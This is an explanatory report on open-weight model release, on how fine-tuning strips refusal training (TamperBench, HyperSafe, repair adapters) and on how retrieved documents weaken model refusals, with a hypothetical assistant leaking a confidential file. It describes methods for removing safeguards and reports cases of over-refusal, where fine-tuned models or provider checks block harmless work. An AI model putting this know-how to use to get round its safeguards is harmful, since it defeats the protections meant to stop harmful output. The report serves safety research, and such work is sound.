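Withholding weights also does harm, and people who favour open release think this harm is often greater than the safety benefit. The clearest harm is to research. Casper and colleagues report that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. Researchers usually see only a hosted model's answers. They can't retrain it or examine its internal workings, and the company can refuse them access. *TamperBench*, for instance, could compare so many models only because their developers had published the weights.

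A developer can provide some of these benefits without publishing the weights, by describing its training data, publishing its test methods, or lending the model to researchers under a contract. Casper and colleagues think openness about research, methods and evaluations will be as necessary as open weights to a science of managing these risks. But a company that lends a model can choose friendly researchers, and people outside the arrangement can't repeat their experiments.

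Many organisations have privacy reasons for using open-weight models. A law firm, for example, can run one on its own computers without sending confidential documents to a provider. People can also adapt such a model to their needs and collaborate on it more easily, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. Most of these users don't need the strongest hacking or biology model, so a policy that restricts only the most dangerous releases would have little effect on them.

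Defenders may have more to lose if weights are withheld. A power company that has found a flaw in its own network might not want to describe it to a foreign AI provider before repairing it. It might also need a model that doesn't refuse to write attack code for a test. In its policy, DeepSeek weighs the risk of misuse against benefits that include letting security teams run open weights locally. This is a strong argument for giving defenders capable models, but a weaker one for releasing those models to everyone on the same day.

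Open weights also spread power. If only a few companies hold the best models, those companies and their governments decide who can use them. The US government order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 could not have cut off a local copy. That makes a dangerous release hard to correct, but it also protects people if a provider or government unfairly withdraws a useful model.

Some people worry that if careful developers withhold their weights, users will move to less careful ones. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, expect the worldwide adoption of Chinese open-weight models to change which technology people rely on, and perhaps to affect AI safety and competition. A developer that stops publishing could lose its influence over the safety practices that others copy. But publishing a strong model to compete with a careless rival helps safety only if the model is harder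 to misuse than the rival's. Once attackers have removed the refusals from both models, they may differ little.

The steady supply of strong open-weight models may also not last. Meinhardt and Nong are uncertain whether Chinese developers can keep making money from these models, or whether the Chinese government will continue to support them. A company could stop publishing its best weights for business reasons and describe the decision as a safety measure. If it also kept its risk analysis private, as DeepSeek's policy would allow, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason.

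For a model that is good at hacking, a compromise would be for the developer to give defenders early access through a hosted service and publish the weights once the defenders have repaired the most serious flaws. The developer should decide in advance which repairs to wait for. Otherwise, it will be tempted to publish as soon as a competitor does, even if the defenders haven't finished.

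## Whether safeguards in the weights survive fine-tuning

Refusal training is included in every copy of a model's weights, but further training often undoes it. In independent tests, deliberate attempts to remove refusals have almost always succeeded. Ordinary fine-tuning has less predictable effects. It makes some models much less safe and others more likely to refuse than before.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

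Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can override a model's safeguards. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes how a team fine-tuned two language models on only ten harmful examples. This overrode many of the models' safeguards and cost $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The models became more willing to help with many kinds of harmful request that the team had never trained them on. The team concluded that the training had only removed a general restraint on bad behaviour already present in the models.

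Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving it able to recognise harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports this in three models that take sound as input. After fine-tuning on harmless recordings, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers chose harmless recordings that were especially damaging to the models' safety, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to what a typical company would see.

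Much of the effect of refusal training is in the first few words of an answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on what it has already written, so an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces this to the learning signal, which is strong at the start of an answer and fades later on. During training, the error at each token is:

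```
error  =  −ln(p)
```

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a model without refusal training gives the opening word "Sorry" a probability of 1%, so the error is about 4.6. The rest of a standard refusal is easy to predict after that word. If the model gives the next word a probability of 90%, the error is only about 0.1. Training therefore corrects the prediction of the first word far more, and changes the later part of the answer little.

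Later training can quickly undo this small change. In five models studied in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning reduced the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) found that a model's preference for opening with a refusal collapses early in standard fine-tuning.

Standard fine-tuning has no reason to preserve refusals, because it rewards a model only for matching the new examples. A hospital's clinical notes contain no requests for help with a weapon, so the training registers no error if the model becomes more likely to answer one. A developer can add a penalty for this:

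```
training error  =  error on the new task  +  β · change in refusal behaviour
```

Ordinary fine-tuning does not penalize changes to the internal patterns that support refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a method that adds such a penalty to try to keep those patterns stable. Stronger penalties preserved more refusals, but the strongest made the model worse at its new task. The person doing the fine-tuning also has to choose to include the penalty.

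*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises two other findings that help explain why so little fine-tuning is enough to remove safeguards. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses. A small change in the right place may therefore have a large effect. Ji and colleagues argued in 2025 that fine-tuning tends to pull a model back towards the behaviour it had after pretraining, because pretraining used much more data than safety training.

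### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety

To find out how fine-tuning affects safety in practice, Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had fine-tuned and shared publicly. They compared each model with the original on 15 public tests, which they grouped into four scores from 0 to 100. Higher is better on all four:

| Original model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
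|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 55.8 → 50.9 | 61.0 → 56.1 | 27.4 → 30.0 | 16.9 → 7.3 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 64.0 → 64.7 | 62.3 → 60.1 | 46.4 → 26.3 | 31.2 → 22.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 64.6 → 66.0 | 74.9 → 66.6 | 35.1 → 31.3 | 36.5 → 23.1 |
| Qwen, 27 billion | 55.0 → 52.7 | 66.5 → 66.6 | 44.6 → 41.1 | 51.4 → 43.0 |

Each cell gives the original model's score, followed by the average for the versions derived from it (eight for the smallest Llama model and four for each of the others). Only knowledge and reasoning scores fell consistently. Refusal of harmful requests fell in two families and rose slightly in the other two.

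Individual models varied widely around these averages. One version of the smallest Llama model lost 14 points on harmful requests, while another gained 6. One version of the smaller Qwen model gained 18 points on harmful requests but lost almost 30 on harmless ones, so it had probably become reluctant to answer requests of any kind.

The average loss of 4.9 points in the smallest Llama family includes one version, out of eight, that isn't evidence about fine-tuning, because it is the model as it was before its developer trained it to follow instructions and refuse. Without it, the average loss falls to 3.1 points, and the loss on cyberattacks falls from 4.8 points to 0.6. Another version, altered to remove its refusals, lost only 1.9 points, which suggests that the tests miss a good deal. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. Han and Takahashi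 also chose well-documented models instead of a random sample. Their audit is good evidence that fine-tuned models vary, but it is much weaker evidence of how much safety a typical one loses.

Results for medical models are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models violated safety rules less often, which is no better than chance. In the MedGemma family, the smaller medical model was less safe than its counterpart and the larger one was safer. A hospital therefore can't assume that medical training has made a model safer or less safe.

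Controlled experiments have found larger losses. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks such as mathematics and classification. The average share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1–5% to 19–31%, depending on the model and the test. On one test, the share for the same model ranged from under 1% to almost 86%, depending on the fine-tuning task. The losses were probably larger than in the public audit partly because these models were very safe to begin with, while the small models in the audit already failed many of the tests before fine-tuning.

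A company that downloads a fine-tuned model usually has no such measurements. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that public repositories hold millions of models, many of them altered versions of a few originals, and that no mechanism exists for evaluating the altered versions before people use them.

### TamperBench and deliberate removal

The most systematic evidence on deliberate removal of safeguards comes from *TamperBench*, a set of standard tests built by researchers at the University of Waterloo, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and several other institutions. Before it, researchers proposing defences each chose their own attacks and measures, so their results were hard to compare.

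The researchers tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different published defences. The researchers used nine kinds of tampering. Two use harmless fine-tuning to imitate accidental tampering, six use harmful fine-tuning, and one leaves the weights unchanged but alters the model's internal activity while it runs.

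An attack can make a model both more compliant and less intelligent, so the researchers measured safety and usefulness together. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complied and on how specific and convincing its answer was. For usefulness, they used a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They tried many variations of each attack and reported:

```
result  =  highest harmfulness score among attacked models with U₁ ≥ 0.9 · U₀
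```

The result counts only if the model's usefulness score after the attack (U₁) is at least 90% of its score before the attack (U₀). Without this limit, the most harmful-looking version of one Qwen model scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%. It complied readily, but its answers would probably have been little practical help to a criminal.

Even with the limit, all 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning produced similar average scores, from 0.76 to 0.84, so a defence that stopped only one of them would achieve little.

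Of the five defended models, the one that best resisted deliberate attack used TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would accept such a large drop in knowledge-test performance to lower the worst-case score by 0.12.

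Another defence, CRL, builds on circuit breaking and did better against accidental loss of safeguards. After harmless fine-tuning, the model with CRL had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, and it kept its general knowledge. CRL made almost no difference against deliberate attacks, but it could still be worth using in a model that developers expect hospitals and schools to fine-tune.

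Among models without added defences, safety training did not consistently reduce harmfulness after tampering. Qwen models that had received the developer's later training, which includes any refusal training, were usually slightly less harmful than versions that had only been pretrained. Llama models with the later training scored as slightly more harmful than those without it. Both kinds of Llama model refused about equally often, but the ones with later training wrote better answers, so a model can get a worse harmfulness score just because it is more competent.

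The researchers also applied seven published defences to three models themselves. No combination withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the attacks still mostly succeeded. The researchers then adjusted two defences to resist a much weaker attack. One reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 in one model but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in another. Against a full-strength attack, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 in any model. These defences therefore don't stop a persistent attacker, though they may stop someone who makes only a brief attempt.

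Larger models did no better in a smaller trial with one kind of harmful fine-tuning. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-parameter relative. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter relative.

*TamperBench* is strong evidence that people can remove refusals from open-weight models, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the altered models are, because a convincing answer may not work in practice. The models in its main comparison had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest open-weight models, although the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes the tested models as leading ones. *TamperBench* also left out defences that keep knowledge out of a model, such as filtering its training data.

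Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) independently tested two published defences in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* and found that they often failed against simple, well-known attacks.

### Fine-tuning on a provider's own service

A provider that offers hosted fine-tuning can inspect both the customer's examples and the resulting model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes both checks. Before training, the service screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds.

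OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts and instructions for self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. Each category has its own pass mark. If a model fails, the company blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed.

Testing the finished model is probably more important than screening the fine-tuning data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) observes that filters can catch openly harmful examples but usually miss harmless ones that happen to weaken a model's safety. Testing can reveal the damage whatever its source, if the tests cover the right subjects. Microsoft's four test categories don't mention hacking or biological weapons, and OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well.

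Outsiders find it hard to judge how well providers' checks work. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and found signs of built-in safeguards, including a safety evaluation in the training log. They couldn't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone because they couldn't see what else OpenAI had done. Screening hasn't reliably stopped determined customers. *TamperBench* notes that researchers have made harmful models from training data that providers' filters accepted.

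The checks can also block harmless work. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a model for planning data analysis had failed the safety tests, although an earlier model trained on the same data had passed. According to the reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but a failed test can keep a business from using a working product, whereas a classifier's false alarm usually blocks only one answer.

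If a harmful model passes these checks, the provider can still detect the attack and revoke access, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes. These protections help only customers who can get hosted fine-tuning, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve version. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026 and that remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Some of OpenAI's former customers may turn to open-weight models and would then have to do the screening and testing themselves.

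### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A company that finds its fine-tuned model has become less safe could repeat the safety training, but this costs money and may undo some of what the model has just learned. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper repairs. *SafeTune* (2026), for example, is a software library for measuring how much safety a model has lost and restoring it. Its developers intend it for whoever did the fine-tuning, who is in the best position to fix the problem.

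Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter transfers part of the original model's safety behaviour to versions that other people have fine-tuned. They compare how the original model processes harmful and harmless requests, and store the difference as a small change to the weights. A company can add this change to any fine-tuned version of the same original without further training, and can remove it later. The average scores of the fine-tuned models changed as follows:

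| Original model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen, 27 billion | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

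Han and Takahashi compare these gains with what fine-tuning had taken away:

```
share of the loss repaired  =  (repaired score − fine-tuned score) / (original score − fine-tuned score)
```

For the smallest Llama family, the repair recovered about 55% of the loss in the overall average. On harmful requests it recovered 173% of the loss, so the repaired models refused these more often than the original did. But in all four families, the repaired models also answered harmless requests less often. This side effect was largest in the 27-billion-parameter family, where the overall average fell slightly.

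The gains are also uncertain. When Han and Takahashi used one judge's labels instead of the majority label from three, the safety gain for the small models sometimes became a loss. Three of the eight models in the smallest Llama family got worse overall after the repair. A company should therefore test its own model before and after adding the adapter, including on harmless requests.

HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged. Aliev and colleagues attach a second network, about 3–4% of the size of the main model, which reads the main model's internal activity and estimates whether a request is harmful. The system refuses requests classified as harmful, and the main model answers the rest. Another network generates this safety network for each new fine-tuned model from a small sample of its internal activity, so the company doesn't have to train one.

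Aliev and colleagues tested the method on models fine-tuned for 12 tasks they had kept out of its training. It reduced the rate of harmful answers, which had averaged between 19% and 31%, to no more than 0.7% in any model. Average accuracy on the tasks fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for the Llama models and from 73.0% to 72.8% for the Qwen models. Two of the Llama models lost about 3.5 percentage points each.

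A repair that edits the weights using a single safety example reduced harmful answers almost as much on one of the tests, but it cut the Llama models' average accuracy to 54.0%, which is a good reason to keep the repair separate from the model. HyperSafe's results are also more impressive than the Safety Direction Adapter's, but the two teams used different models and tests. Aliev and colleagues tested mainly plain harmful requests, not the disguised ones that attackers have used against other classifiers, so determined users would probably get past the safeguard more often than in these tests.

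Both methods suit a company that has downloaded a fine-tuned model and doesn't know how it was trained. The company wants its chatbot to refuse harmful requests, so it has a reason to keep the repair installed. Someone who wants harmful answers can leave out or remove either repair, so Han and Takahashi don't claim that their method works against people who control the weights. They also warn that the information in an adapter could help someone weaken a model's refusals, and plan to release it in stages.

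### What would settle the question

A safeguard in the weights would count as durable if removing it cost a meaningful share of what it would cost to train a model with the same ability from scratch:

```
durability  =  cost of removing the safeguard / cost of training the ability from scratch
```

If removing a safeguard took as much compute as training the model from scratch, a durability of 1, an attacker would gain nothing from having the weights. Refusal training has a durability close to zero, and in independent tests the best tamper-resistant methods have lasted for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Data filtering has done better. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but that is only about 0.05% of the number used to pretrain them. If each token takes about the same compute in fine-tuning as in pretraining, the models would have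 to withstand about 18 times as many tokens to reach a durability of even 1%.

Convincing evidence that a safeguard survives fine-tuning would have to come from people who didn't build it and could attack it however they liked. They would also have to show that the protected model was still useful, which is important given TAR's result. Even then, their estimate of how hard the safeguard is to remove would hold only until somebody found an easier attack. Because the first person to succeed can upload the altered model for everyone else, removal has to be hard enough to deter the most capable attacker willing to share the model.

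## Whether retrieval and semantic search get round a model's safeguards

In experiments published since 2025, many models refused requests less often when they had documents to work from, even though retrieval, unlike fine-tuning, leaves a model's weights unchanged. Retrieval can also give a model knowledge that it never learned in training. A search tool can show someone a dangerous or confidential passage directly, without giving the model a chance to refuse.

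### How semantic search ranks passages

To make documents searchable by meaning, a company first splits them into passages, often of a paragraph each. An embedding model, which is a neural network trained to recognise similar meanings, turns each passage into a vector, or list of numbers. The one that She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* produces 768 numbers for each passage. The company stores these vectors in an index. When someone types a query, the embedding model turns that into a vector too, and the search tool ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match its direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

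```
similarity(q, d)  =  (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)
```

Here q is the query's vector and d is a passage's vector. To get q · d, the tool multiplies each number in q by the matching number in d and adds up the results. |q| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

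Suppose vectors had only three numbers, and the query "laptop won't switch on" became (3, 4, 0), which has a length of 5:

| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do when a computer fails to boot | (4, 3, 0) | (12 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| How to switch on the coffee machine | (0, 3, 4) | (0 + 12 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0.48 |
| Office closing dates | (0, 0, 5) | (0 + 0 + 0) / (5 × 5) | 0 |

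A keyword search would probably rank the coffee machine passage first, because it contains "switch on". Semantic search ranks the computer passage first, although it shares no words with the query. A RAG system then adds the top few passages to the model's prompt.

The formula doesn't depend on whether a passage is dangerous or confidential, or on who is asking, so some other part of the system has to check those things.

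### Finding harmful passages without a model's answer

BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, tested how search tools respond to harmful requests. They had a language model write a harmful passage for each of 520 requests and mixed these passages with ordinary ones from Wikipedia. The best of six search tools ranked the matching passage first for 61% of the requests. The four tools built on language models ranked it in their top five for at least 78%. Two of those four were built on models with safety training, but that training made little difference to the search results. The tools that were better at harmless searches were generally better at harmful ones too.

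The experiment doesn't show how often people would find such material in a real collection, since the researchers had put it there. Machine-written passages may also be unusually easy for search tools to match. But if an application displays its search results, refusal training in the chatbot can't stop a user from reading them.

BehnamGhader and colleagues also gave the passages to chatbots. With ten passages in its prompt, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 67% of the requests. The passages supplied the information and may also have made the model more willing to use it, and the figure doesn't separate these two effects. The effect of supplying knowledge is clearer in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which could answer questions about biology papers when the abstracts were in the prompt.

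### Unsafe answers from safe documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) were the first to show that retrieval can make models less safe even when nobody has tampered with the documents. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Their search tool ranked paragraphs by the words they shared with the question, not by meaning. They then used a classifier to judge whether the answers were safe.

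Retrieval greatly changed the behavior of eight of the eleven models, usually by making unsafe answers much more common. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and those answers spread from 7 of the study's 16 risk categories to all 16. The results were almost the same whether the researchers told the models to use only the retrieved documents or to draw on their own knowledge as well.

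The obvious explanation would be that Wikipedia had supplied the harmful information. To check this, An and colleagues had two language models look for harmful answers in the retrieved paragraphs, and counted a paragraph as unsafe only if both agreed. For 94.7% of the questions, all five paragraphs were safe. The table gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe:

| Model | No documents | All documents safe | At least one unsafe document |
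|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
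| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

The last column covers a different mix of questions, since most of the unsafe documents were about malware. It therefore probably overstates how much a harmful document adds. The rise with safe documents is the more surprising result, and it accounts for most of the unsafe answers:

```
Llama 3, 8 billion:   0.947 × 7.9%  +  0.053 × 31.5%   =   7.5%  +  1.7%   =   9.2%
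```

If the company running this system removed every unsafe document, the rate would fall only from 9.2% to 7.9%, assuming the affected questions then had the same rate as the rest.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the models sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, one model turned a document about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. At other times, a model added its own knowledge, although it had been told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources looks too different from the requests in safety training to trigger a refusal.

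They examined three factors that might explain the differences between models. The first was the model's safety without retrieval, and the models ranked in much the same order of safety once they had documents. The second was the documents themselves. Even one could change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to increase the unsafe answers. The third was the model's skill at using documents, which explains why Gemma seemed unaffected. Gemma refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, so it was probably failing at the task rather than recognising danger.

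### Separating the topic from the answer

An and colleagues used whatever documents the search tool returned, so they couldn't control how close those documents came to answering the question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves, which also meant that a model couldn't look safe just because a poor search tool had missed the harmful document. They put 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and random harmless documents.

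The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered accurately:

| Model | No documents | Answer in the document | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3, 8 billion | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
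| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Some of the questions concern historical events, so an accurate answer isn't always harmful. The researchers therefore also ran three harm classifiers on the answers, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two flagged it. By this measure too, every model was least safe when a document contained the answer. With documents that only shared the topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe but still gave few unsafe answers, and only Qwen became much less safe.

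The study confirms that a model's safety without retrieval is a poor guarantee of its safety with retrieval. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe when the documents contained the answer or shared its topic. The study also qualifies the earlier finding, because safe documents on a dangerous topic had a large effect on only one of the five models. Long prompts alone don't seem to make models less safe, since all the models were safest with random documents. But many of those refusals are weak evidence of safety, because they stated only that the documents lacked the information, which doesn't show that the models would have withheld it.

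The studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser based their questions on details in particular Wikipedia articles. A small model might not have learned those details, so it could reveal little even if the documents had weakened its refusals. An and colleagues used more general questions, which a model could more often answer from memory.

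### Wikipedia and the open web

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares Wikipedia search with search of the open web, where pages are more varied and mostly unchecked. Both were tested with the same five small models and two sets of harmful requests. Without search, the models refused an average of 97% of the requests in one set and 84% in the other. With Wikipedia search, they refused 80% and 63%. With open-web search in the same software, they refused 78% and 61%. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from adding search, and very little from extending it to the web.

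Yu and colleagues suggest that the instructions to search and summarise may be partly responsible, because they direct the model towards completing a task. They report similar declines with keyword search and vector-based retrieval. Web search made no significant difference to how one of the models handled harmless requests, which suggests that the decline was specific to harmful ones.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested how individual web pages affect models' answers to harmful requests. The study matched 1,405 real pages to 320 kinds of harmful request and scored answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Across eight open-weight models, the average score rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.66 with a relevant one. Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised it to 2.25. In one case, a model refused to write a bomb threat without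 a page but wrote one when given a page about evacuating a building. With irrelevant pages, the average was 1.72, so a page's relevance to the request mattered more than its presence.

These results match *RAG-Safety-Bench* better than the averages suggest. Both studies tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of the same sizes. Nawal and colleagues found that pages opposing the harm made Qwen much more compliant but had no reliable effect on the other two. The effect was also small in most of the closed models they tested, at less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, though scores for two Gemini models rose by 0.4 and 0.6.

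The order of events also made some difference. If a model fetched the page before it received the harmful request, the average score was 2.44 instead of 2.66. The researchers think a model that has already begun to act on a request becomes less likely to refuse it.

### A company assistant that reveals a confidential file

A search tool can also expose information in response to a perfectly innocent request. Suppose Priya, an engineer, asks her company's assistant to help her write goals for the next quarter. The tool finds four files:

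| File | Similarity to the request | Who can open it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring plan | 0.81 | Everyone, by mistake | Goes into the prompt |
| Her team's last set of goals | 0.78 | Her team | Goes into the prompt |
| Notes on her colleagues' pay | 0.74 | Human resources | The permission check removes it |
| Canteen menu | 0.12 | Everyone | Ranks too low |

Priya's job ends in February, according to the plan, and the assistant suggests goals for finding a new one. She asked for nothing harmful, so the model had no reason to refuse. Its answer was accurate and polite, and a classifier for weapons or abuse would not have blocked it. A model with stronger refusals would probably reveal the plan too. The fault is in the retrieval layer, because correcting the file's permissions would keep the plan out of the prompt whichever model the company used.

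The example follows a comedy sketch described in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026). An executive at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, told John that the company had seen many real cases of agents revealing information to employees who shouldn't have had it. Zenity benefits from such worries, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when organisations introduce its Copilot assistant. Copilot shows people only files they already have permission to view. But before they had an assistant, few employees would have spent hours looking through old folders, which kept many badly secured files from being found.

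### Controls on retrieval and what they miss

A company can begin by choosing which documents enter the index. Leaving out the restructuring plan would have kept it from every user and every model. But curation also takes documents away from people who need them, and dangerous details can be in unexpected places. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found 987 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles could help answer, 304 of them about explosives. Curation also doesn't stop safe documents from weakening a model's refusals. Outsiders who can add material, for example by sending an email, can attempt prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document for the model to follow.

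Permission checks let a company keep a sensitive document in the index and show it only to the right people. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes copying each document's list of permitted readers into the index and filtering the results by the user's identity at every search. The copied list can go out of date if an owner later restricts the file. The check also enforces permissions even when they are wrong, as Priya's case shows.

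Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue that these checks must follow fixed rules, because filters that rely on a model's judgement will sometimes fail. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a system that uses language models to enforce permissions and reported 85% accuracy, which is far too low for payroll records. Bhatt and colleagues would also check the permissions of everyone who will receive the answer. Otherwise, an assistant drafting Alice's reply to Bob could include facts from files that Bob isn't allowed to open.

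Retrieval gives a company more control over access than fine-tuning does, because the company can withhold a document from one user at search time but can't remove it from a fine-tuned model for a single conversation. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore give a fine-tuned model only to people who are allowed to read every sensitive document in its training data. Checking permissions on individual documents doesn't fully protect secrets, however. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model may infer a secret by combining several documents that are harmless on their own.

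Developers can also check retrieved passages before they reach the model. Nawal and colleagues tried this with a standard safety classifier, which flagged only 39% of the pages that directly supported a harmful act. Given the page together with the harmful request, it flagged 86% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. But when the researchers replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, it caught only 35%. The classifier was evidently responding more to the request than to the page, so it offers little protection against someone who words a request innocently.

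Filtering the final answer guards against both harmful documents and weakened refusals. In the same study, filtering reduced the share of answers with a harm score of at least 3 from 47% to 5%, compared with 4% for filtered answers without retrieval. But the filter had a false-alarm rate of 21–25%, which would make it very annoying in an ordinary workplace.

Retrieved documents can also make safety classifiers less accurate. She et al. added harmless Wikipedia passages to the text that five classifiers read, and the classifiers changed their verdicts on about 11% of requests and 8% of answers, mostly from right to wrong. A developer could give the classifier only the question and the answer, but it would then lack context it sometimes needs.

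An answer filter also can't protect Priya's company unless it knows that the plan is confidential. Some companies label such files and set rules that stop an assistant from summarising them, but these rules can fail. John reports that in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a coding error that had let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential. The emails were in users' own sent and draft folders, so the exposure was less serious than Priya's. Even when a rule works, Microsoft says Copilot can still link to a file that it won't summarise, and a title such as "Restructuring plan" reveals a good deal.

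### What applies to the open web and what remains to be tested

Curating the index and checking permissions work only for a document store that somebody controls. A company can't remove a page from the web or decide who may read it, though it can limit its assistant to approved sites. Checks on requests, retrieved passages and answers can work for both a controlled store and the web.

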